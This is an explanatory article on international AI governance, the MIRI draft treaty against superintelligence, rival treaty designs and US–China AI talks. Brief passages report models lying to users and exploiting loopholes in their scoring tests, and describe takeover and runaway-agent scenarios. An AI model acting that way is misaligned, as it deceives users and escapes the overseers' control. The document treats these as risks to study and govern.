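# International AI governance and a US–China treaty on superintelligence

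## What kinds of agreement govern AI between states?

International AI governance is the body of treaties, declarations, standards and laws through which states try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Almost all of it dates from 2019 or later, and very little has legal force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a line of communication for serious incidents. Some researchers want the two governments to go much further and lead a treaty against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Neither government has announced talks on such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation,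 contains a full draft, called the MIRI draft here.

### Treaties, declarations, standards and laws

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whether it is called a treaty, convention, protocol or pact. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Eunews (2024) described it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. The United States and the European Union signed on the first day, but a signature does not normally oblige a party to carry out a treaty. For that, the party must ratify the treaty, which is the formal act of consent, and the treaty must enter into force, which usually happens once enough parties have ratified. The European Union did not ratify until 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of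 Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists signatures by Canada and Japan from February 2025 but no ratification by either.

A non-binding agreement, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, creates political expectations but no legal duty. An agreement is non-binding because it is political in nature or falls under the domestic law of those who made it, according to Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies and develops international law. In his account, it does not matter whether anyone can bring a claim over the agreement. So a treaty with no court or inspectors still binds its parties, and a declaration does not become binding because its signatories report on their progress every year.

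The Commission has not finished its work on the subject. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented five draft conclusions that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted. One point of dispute is whether a non-binding text can influence how lawyers read binding rules. The Commission's special rapporteur wanted to consider that effect, but Oyarzabal had reservations.

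A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on through a standards body. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies follow standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

A national law can also limit what foreign companies do, even if no foreign government has agreed to it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

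### What superintelligence means, and why people disagree about it

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), does not exist. Researchers distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform at human level across all cognitive fields. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first.

The worry about loss of control starts from the way developers build AI today. An automated training process adjusts a model's weights, hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, until its outputs score well. Engineers can identify some features in those numbers, but they cannot say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, and they cannot directly set its goals. While a model is weak, its makers can watch for bad behaviour and retrain it. Scher and colleagues think that this stops working at some level of capability, because humanity could no longer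 recover from a failure. A system that far ahead of people might disempower them deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal unrelated to human survival. There may also be little warning, because once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the step to substantially superhuman systems could take months or a few years.

Part of this argument rests on observation. Developers have tried to stop their models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in the tests that score them, and Scher and colleagues cite a string of cases up to 2025 in which they failed. The later steps extrapolate from systems that people can retrain to systems that they could not, and there is no direct test of that extrapolation. Expert opinion is a loose guide. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10%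 chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents put the chance below 10%.

Some critics doubt the concept of superintelligence itself. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the concern should be power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence measured on a single scale is a poor guide to it. They argued that people have always used tools to increase their power and can use AI the same way. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at a pace that institutions largely set, and think that monitoring, audits and limits on a system's access can keep it under control.

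Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether dangerous failures would first appear in small, recoverable forms. If so, society can learn from them, as it has with other technologies. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when it is too late to learn. President Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as CNA reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

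### "Super intelligence" as an official name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had told reporters a few days earlier that the old name "means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump's order gives "SI" the same definition that an existing US statute gives AI, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, as Business Today explained in *'AI is like fake news'*, so an ordinary spam filter would seem to qualify. The definition could still change, because the order gave Trump's science and technology adviser 60 days, until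 28 November 2026, to propose a new federal one.

Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the White House's term invites confusion with the researchers' term. The same article mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the development of superintelligence, by which they mean ASI. The White House uses the term for AI in general, including products that millions of people already use.

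The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" is about AI, and nobody has presented it as a negotiation about ASI. The White House described its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plans for it included evaluating advanced models before release and preserving human control, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Those subjects bear on ASI, but they did not include a halt to its development.

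The name "super intelligence" is not fully settled. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept to "artificial intelligence" in the same statement.

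### Why the United States and China matter most

Most work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, takes place in the United States and China. American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading chips, and the US government limits China's access to them through export controls, national rules that ban the sale of goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. China also has its own chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them highly competitive in 2025, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025).

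Estimates of the US lead over China in AI vary widely. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people put it at two. The first estimate is about a year old, and the field changes by the month. Trump gave no data for his and was arguing against opening American technology to China.

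A short gap makes a pause by the United States alone nearly worthless, which is a reason to seek a joint one. But the longer the gap, the more the United States would lose from a joint halt, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as one would expect from someone who believes the gap is long.

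A halt by the United States and China alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, likely in a couple of years. They are betting that a coalition led by both powers could draw in nearly all other states or hold back those that refused.

### Training computation and FLOP

A treaty that limits AI development needs something to measure, and most proposals use the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training is measured in total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

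For language models a common rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations (FLOP).

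One can also calculate the total from the hardware. A thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. This makes the unit attractive for a treaty, because it is easier to verify that another party is keeping an agreement when inspectors can start by counting large, costly objects.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The MIRI draft would set two, prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models were trained with more computation than the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

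FLOP is only a proxy for the abilities people fear. It measures the computation used to train a model, and each year better algorithms and data make models more capable for the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they set their limits low. They would also restrict some research.

### How a treaty can relate to what already exists

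A treaty on superintelligence would join a crowded field, and it could complement an existing agreement, conflict with it or build on it.

A treaty complements existing agreements if it imposes a duty that nothing else does. The MIRI draft does this on at least one point, since it would cap the size of training runs and none of the international agreements in the table below does.

Two texts conflict in the strict sense when one requires an act that the other forbids, so that a state cannot honour both. For example, a country that had promised in a trade agreement to sell AI chips to its neighbour, and then joined a treaty that barred the sale, would have to break one of its promises. Only legal duties can conflict in this way, so a state that departs from a declaration to obey a treaty breaks no law, though it may lose some goodwill.

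Two texts can also conflict because their aims are opposed, so that success under one would count as failure under the other, even where a state could comply with both on paper. InfoCom reported that in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang committed China to open-source development and to sharing its know-how with developing countries. The MIRI draft would prohibit research that advances towards ASI. These aims can coexist when the know-how is about, for example, medical or agricultural software, but they conflict when it is about training the most advanced models.

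Finally, a treaty builds on an older agreement if it uses that agreement's rules, bodies or findings and would lose a part it needs without them. For example, a treaty whose parties sent their warnings over the US–China incident channel would build on that channel. A mention in the preamble would not count. A treaty can also relate to the same agreement in more than one way, for instance by borrowing its definitions while working against its purpose.

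### The main existing efforts

"Yes" under a country means that it endorsed the text or takes part in the work.

| Effort | Year | Members | Binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | OECD members and other adherents | No | Yes | No |
| G20 AI Principles | 2019 | G20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | UNESCO member states | No | No (outside UNESCO at the time) | Yes |
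| REAIM Call to Action on military AI | 2023 | About 60 states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration on military AI | 2023 | More than 50 states | No | Yes | No |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | G7 | No | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | 28 states and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | National standards bodies | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | 2024 | All UN members | No | Yes | Yes |
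| EU AI Act | 2024 | 27 EU states | Yes, as EU law | No | No |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | 2024 | European and other states, and the EU | Yes, for parties once in force | Signed | No |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 2024 | Nine states and the EU | No | Yes | No |
| Paris AI summit statement | 2025 | About 60 states | No | No | Yes |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | All UN members | No | Opposed | Yes |
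| New Delhi AI summit declaration | 2026 | More than 80 states | No | Yes | Yes |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 2026 | Two states | No | Yes | Yes |

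## What would a US–China treaty on superintelligence say?

The MIRI draft has a preamble and fifteen articles. Besides capping training, it covers the chips that training needs, research that could make a cap useless, the body that would run the system, and the treatment of states that cheat, leave or never join. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this from arms control, especially the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They offer the text as an illustration and call its numbers guesses. They leave many definitions to annexes they have not written, and expect that real governments would divide the contents among several agreements.

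### The ban on developing ASI

Under Article I, each party would promise not to develop or deploy ASI, or try to, and to stop everyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Parties would also have to avoid activities that "materially advance" towards ASI, because nobody knows how close to it developers can safely go. Each party would have to assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures to prevent ASI in states outside the treaty.

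This goes further than the NPT, under which the nuclear powers promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them anyway, and the NPT survived. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on ASI could not survive even one such failure.

Article II defines ASI as AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system could meet that definition without being superintelligent in the usual sense, and inspectors could hardly test whether a system met it. Under the draft, the parties would therefore presume that anyone who trained AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation was aiming to build ASI. In practice, the treaty would restrict ASI mainly through its limits on training.

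Scher and colleagues adapted their definition of AI from an American bill to protect whistleblowers. They admit that it may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers, but they kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to pursue ASI by other methods.

### Limits on training

The draft sets three limits on training and one on chip ownership. An "H100-equivalent" is any hardware that calculates as fast as one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

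| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, up to those limits | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, in a monitored facility |

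The limit of 10²³ FLOP exists because of models that have already been trained. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall those weights, but it could stop people from making large changes to the models. Article IV also covers further training of models that developers build after the treaty starts. The limit applies to each run separately, and the article has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model, so an annex would have to supply one.

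For training runs between 10²² FLOP and the upper limits, the developer's government would notify the treaty's technical body before training began and provide all the code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. One American and one Chinese inspector, both physically present at the facility, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

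These rules would apply in every member state. A software company in Brazil that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese official. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

People could go on using the AI they already have. The draft caps training, which builds a model, but mostly leaves inference, which means running a finished model, unrestricted. Scher and colleagues' reason was that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. If a finished model could do a large share of AI research, a cap on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control how people used the model, which they acknowledge would be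 more invasive. Their assessment of existing models is now more than a year old, and negotiators would have to redo it.

### Registering and tracking chips

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from May 2026, compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen chips because few private individuals own that much hardware and because a prohibited training run on it would take about two years.

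Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to find every larger cluster on its territory and place it in a declared facility. The party would then submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be monitored, while small clusters might have to move into larger centres, though their owners could still use them remotely. Any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had supervised their destruction.

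The 120-day deadline looks too short. The paper's own appendix estimates that officials could start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and be monitoring all those above 100 by day 100. It allows about two years for clusters of between 16 and 100, so a government acting in good faith could miss the deadline for its smallest clusters.

Article VI would extend the monitoring to chip factories. A plant that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the United States and China could jointly limit how many chips the world produced each year. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other. But every sale of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

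States outside the treaty would normally get neither. Under the draft, members would also need authorisation to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. That technology is more than a decade old, so the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues want access to chips to be a reason to join.

Under Article VII, inspectors and instruments would check what the registered chips were doing. If they could not rule out prohibited work, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence data centres could receive less intrusive checks. This would probably make the treaty easier to accept but might also make it look unfair.

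### Limits on research

Better algorithms would steadily weaken a cap on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation three years earlier. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

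Article VIII would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across many scattered sites, or for evading the computation limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which they would have to prevent. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, and each would need a national agency with the power to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in the field, track where they now worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

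Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would remain legal so long as it did not advance general abilities. It may be hard to tell which research does. A cheaper way to train a drug-discovery model might also be a cheaper way to train a chatbot, and its discoverers might not know that in advance. The draft partly accounts for this by requiring governments to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries.

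Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea". Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in private. The United States still hasn't settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. A 1979 case might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

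### Who would run the treaty

The parties would form a coalition with two organs. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would track chips, review training runs, test models and propose changes to the technical rules. The Executive Council would appoint the director-general, set the budget and approve certain inspections. The Council's first two members would be the United States and China, and either could block any decision. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

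Any other state could join the coalition without getting a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect that powerful states would bargain for seats, and leave the outcome to negotiation. MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would keep it small so that the rules could change quickly, since fewer governments would have to agree.

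Members other than the United States and China would give up a lot. Washington and Beijing could amend the treaty for everyone, because an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed to it. The other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The technical body would also give the two powers everything it learned about other members' chips and training runs, unfiltered. In return, members would keep their access to chips, and only the Council's members would have to pay into the regular budget.

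Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest using Taiwan's approach to nuclear technology as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

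As drafted, the treaty's consensus rule would let each founding power block inspections and findings of violation against itself, where the two trust each other least. The Council must reach consensus to approve a challenge inspection, which would require the host to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. If the United States requested one because it suspected a secret data centre in China, China could use its seat on the Council to block it. The Council also needs consensus to find that a party has broken the treaty.

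The draft offers partial substitutes. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, using satellites and other intelligence, and would promise not to interfere with the other's. Parties would also have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. These measures might reveal a violation, but they would not give inspectors physical access.

### Disputes, force and withdrawal

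A party with a complaint would first raise it with the other party, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation did not settle the complaint, it would go to the Executive Council. The Council could impose more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

Protective actions are the most drastic part of the draft. If a party had "credible evidence" that someone was building ASI or was about to, Article XII would allow it to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility, whether or not the country hosting the project had joined the treaty. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party would first have to try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have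 to explain its action publicly and say what would end it, and it could not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

The party would not need the Council's permission to act. The Council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A state outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. It might also reject the draft's legal argument, which stretches the right of self-defence to cover a system that nobody has built yet.

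Treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spelled theirs out because they think clarity deters cheating and written conditions make abuse less likely. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They acknowledge that precedents show only that states can take a measure, not that it works.

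The treaty would have no end date. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, a formula Scher and colleagues took from older arms treaties. But during those 12 months, it would have to surrender or disable all its registered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still be a target of protective actions.

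Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for these exit terms. A state that left to race for ASI would have little reason to comply with them, and North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. For instance, the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently disable the other's chips.

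### How long the halt would last

The draft is meant to postpone ASI, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. The articles contain no test for when that point has come, but Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions in their commentary, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods would work on ASI, and a single development project under global monitoring. The Council could then relax the limits if both powers agreed.

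They doubt that a short pause would be enough. They think five years might lower the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is, and leaders could always end a long halt early. They are also unconvinced that AI systems could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research themselves, because weak systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly and systems strong enough to solve it might already be dangerous.

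### The route to a full halt

In another appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch six stages that could lead from the present to the treaty and beyond. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would also begin to track chips and fund research on verification. In the second stage, they would set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other in confidence once a year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice before major training runs. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles one item in this stage.

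Negotiations on binding limits would follow, along with joint trials of the methods for checking chips. The halt would begin in the fourth stage, when the treaty takes effect. The fifth stage would be for research on safety and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. In the last stage, the world would build superintelligence.

The gradual route fits poorly with the authors' case for haste. Chips spread further each year, algorithms improve, and a model that could automate AI research would require controls on use as well as training. They argue for stopping before any of this happens. They defend the stages by arguing that there is no political will for the full treaty and that past arms control also developed in steps. But two governments could spend years on declarations and notifications while the later stages became harder to reach.

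### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about ASI to stop. When a conference published the draft in July 2026, they still said that political will was lacking. MIRI replies that people say this about many policies until opinion suddenly shifts, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. Opinion has shifted this way on some policies, but a government can't tell from that whether it will shift on this one.

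The paper also lists the treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without some beneficial AI. Industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets, and the power to monitor data centres and researchers could help an authoritarian government. On this last point, the paper argues that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of ASI. That comparison depends on how likely ASI is. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology would think the treaty creates new surveillance powers to prevent a danger that may never arrive.

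The opposite worry is that the draft is too lenient. It would leave most of the world's AI chips working, so a state that decided to break the treaty could move fast. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, such a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to spare the chips so that people could keep using them for safe purposes, and they admit they may not have found the best balance.

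### Rival and narrower designs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same limits on training and chips as the MIRI draft, and much of the same wording, but would give the US and China much less power. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues that ASI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, in which all parties meet in a conference with one vote each. An executive council of 15 would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection.

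This prevents a state from vetoing an inspection of itself, since eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to the United States or China against its will. It probably also makes those two countries less willing to sign. In other ways the companion draft is gentler on ordinary members. The agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, and a developer could go ahead if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. Any party could block an amendment by rejecting it. But the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft is stricter on research, because it would restrict all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning.

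The proposal also rejects starting with smaller steps that would leave AI research running, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

An older, simpler proposal is *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Its main rule is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computation. It also provides for emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and negotiations on an agency to enforce the cap. It leaves that agency to decide much of what the MIRI draft tries to settle in advance.

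In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. He compared it to the nuclear arms treaty Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. That treaty eliminated a class of missiles, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019. Sanders's call is a political demand, not a treaty text, and it doesn't specify what counts as advanced AI, how long the pause would last or who would verify compliance.

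The reaction shows that such a deal was far off. Trump said in the same period that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chang Jun Yan, who studies military affairs at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, called an agreement between the two governments "next to impossible" because each treats AI as a core national security interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported slowing down in some ways but said the hardest question was what to do if China did not honour the slowdown. The MIRI draft is largely an attempt to solve that problem through inspections and the threat of force.

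Others would try to manage the dangers of the race without stopping it. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, used the AI model Astra to help write a proposal for a permanent Strategic AI Dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead it, and delegations would meet four times a year, preferably in Switzerland. The agenda would cover dangers that neither country can escape alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation, engineered pathogens, financial instability and unsafe frontier models. Bishop wants China's military and security ministries to take part, because civilian regulators could not deal with the most serious of these dangers. Neither side would have to give up legitimate economic or security interests, and the dialogue could later broaden rules that worked. Bishop doubted that the politics would allow it.

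Two security experts focused on military accidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that the two countries forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term for different degrees of machine autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

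These narrower plans require less from both governments and less trust between them. They would not directly prevent ASI, since a company could follow all of Jiang's rules and still build it. They might help a later treaty by giving officials practice at working together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the two countries could cooperate on checking shared safety commitments.

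| Design | What it would forbid | Who would decide | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | ASI, training above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training above 10²³ FLOP, and some research | The United States and China, by consensus | Any state, but without a right to a Council seat |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | The same, with wider limits on research | A council of 15, mostly by majority, and a conference of all parties | Any state |
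| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | AI systems above an agreed amount of computation | An agency still to be negotiated | States worldwide |
| Sanders's call | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development during a pause | Not specified | The United States and China |
| Bill Bishop's Strategic AI Dialogue | Nothing at first | Senior officials of both countries | The United States and China, with wider rules possible later |
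| Sisson's and Jiang's proposals | AI decisions to use nuclear weapons, and autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems | Not specified | The United States and China |

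## What have the United States and China already agreed about AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. They have not signed a treaty on any of this. Most of the record consists of each government's own summaries and officials' remarks to reporters.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

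The first official US–China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them at their summit in California six months earlier. The American officials came from the White House and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led its delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had discussed safety and risk and had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. No second round took place before Biden left office.

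A firmer result came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and the Chinese government both included this in their official accounts of the meeting. It is the only US–China understanding put in writing by both governments that rules out a specific use of AI.

The understanding is narrow. A military could respect it and still use AI to detect incoming missiles, rank targets or advise a president who has minutes to decide. The two leaders did not say how either country could check that the other was complying.

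### Beijing, May 2026

Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the two presidents had decided to start a government dialogue on AI. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, noted at the time that the White House had not confirmed this. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Trump did tell reporters on the flight home that AI "guardrails" had been on the agenda. The Next Web interpreted his remarks as a signal about procedure more than an announcement of policy.

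Analysts differed on what the visit had achieved. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said the summit's new Board of Trade would deal with non-sensitive goods and leave AI, advanced chips and Taiwan "outside the room". Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai were more hopeful and thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

Later reporting supported the Chinese account. By July the two governments were planning AI talks for September, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report.

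### Washington, September 2026

Those talks took place on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and He Lifeng led them as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. Bessent hoped they could reach a common view of the main risks, including non-state actors and runaway agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and escape their operators' control.

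Putting AI under the trade talks has a clear advantage because the trade teams already meet often, whereas the Geneva talks had no regular schedule. But it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, and they might stop if the trade talks broke down. The current trade truce runs out in January 2027, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the American chip rule of 16 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

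Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House published the American terms in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry issued a one-page statement. Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for incidents, and another session in November. They use different names for the technology, but their other differences are small.

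China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went a little further than either document reportedly did. He said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). He did not define misuse. Both governments would probably count a criminal gang's use of AI to attack a bank as misuse, but they might disagree about censorship or surveillance.

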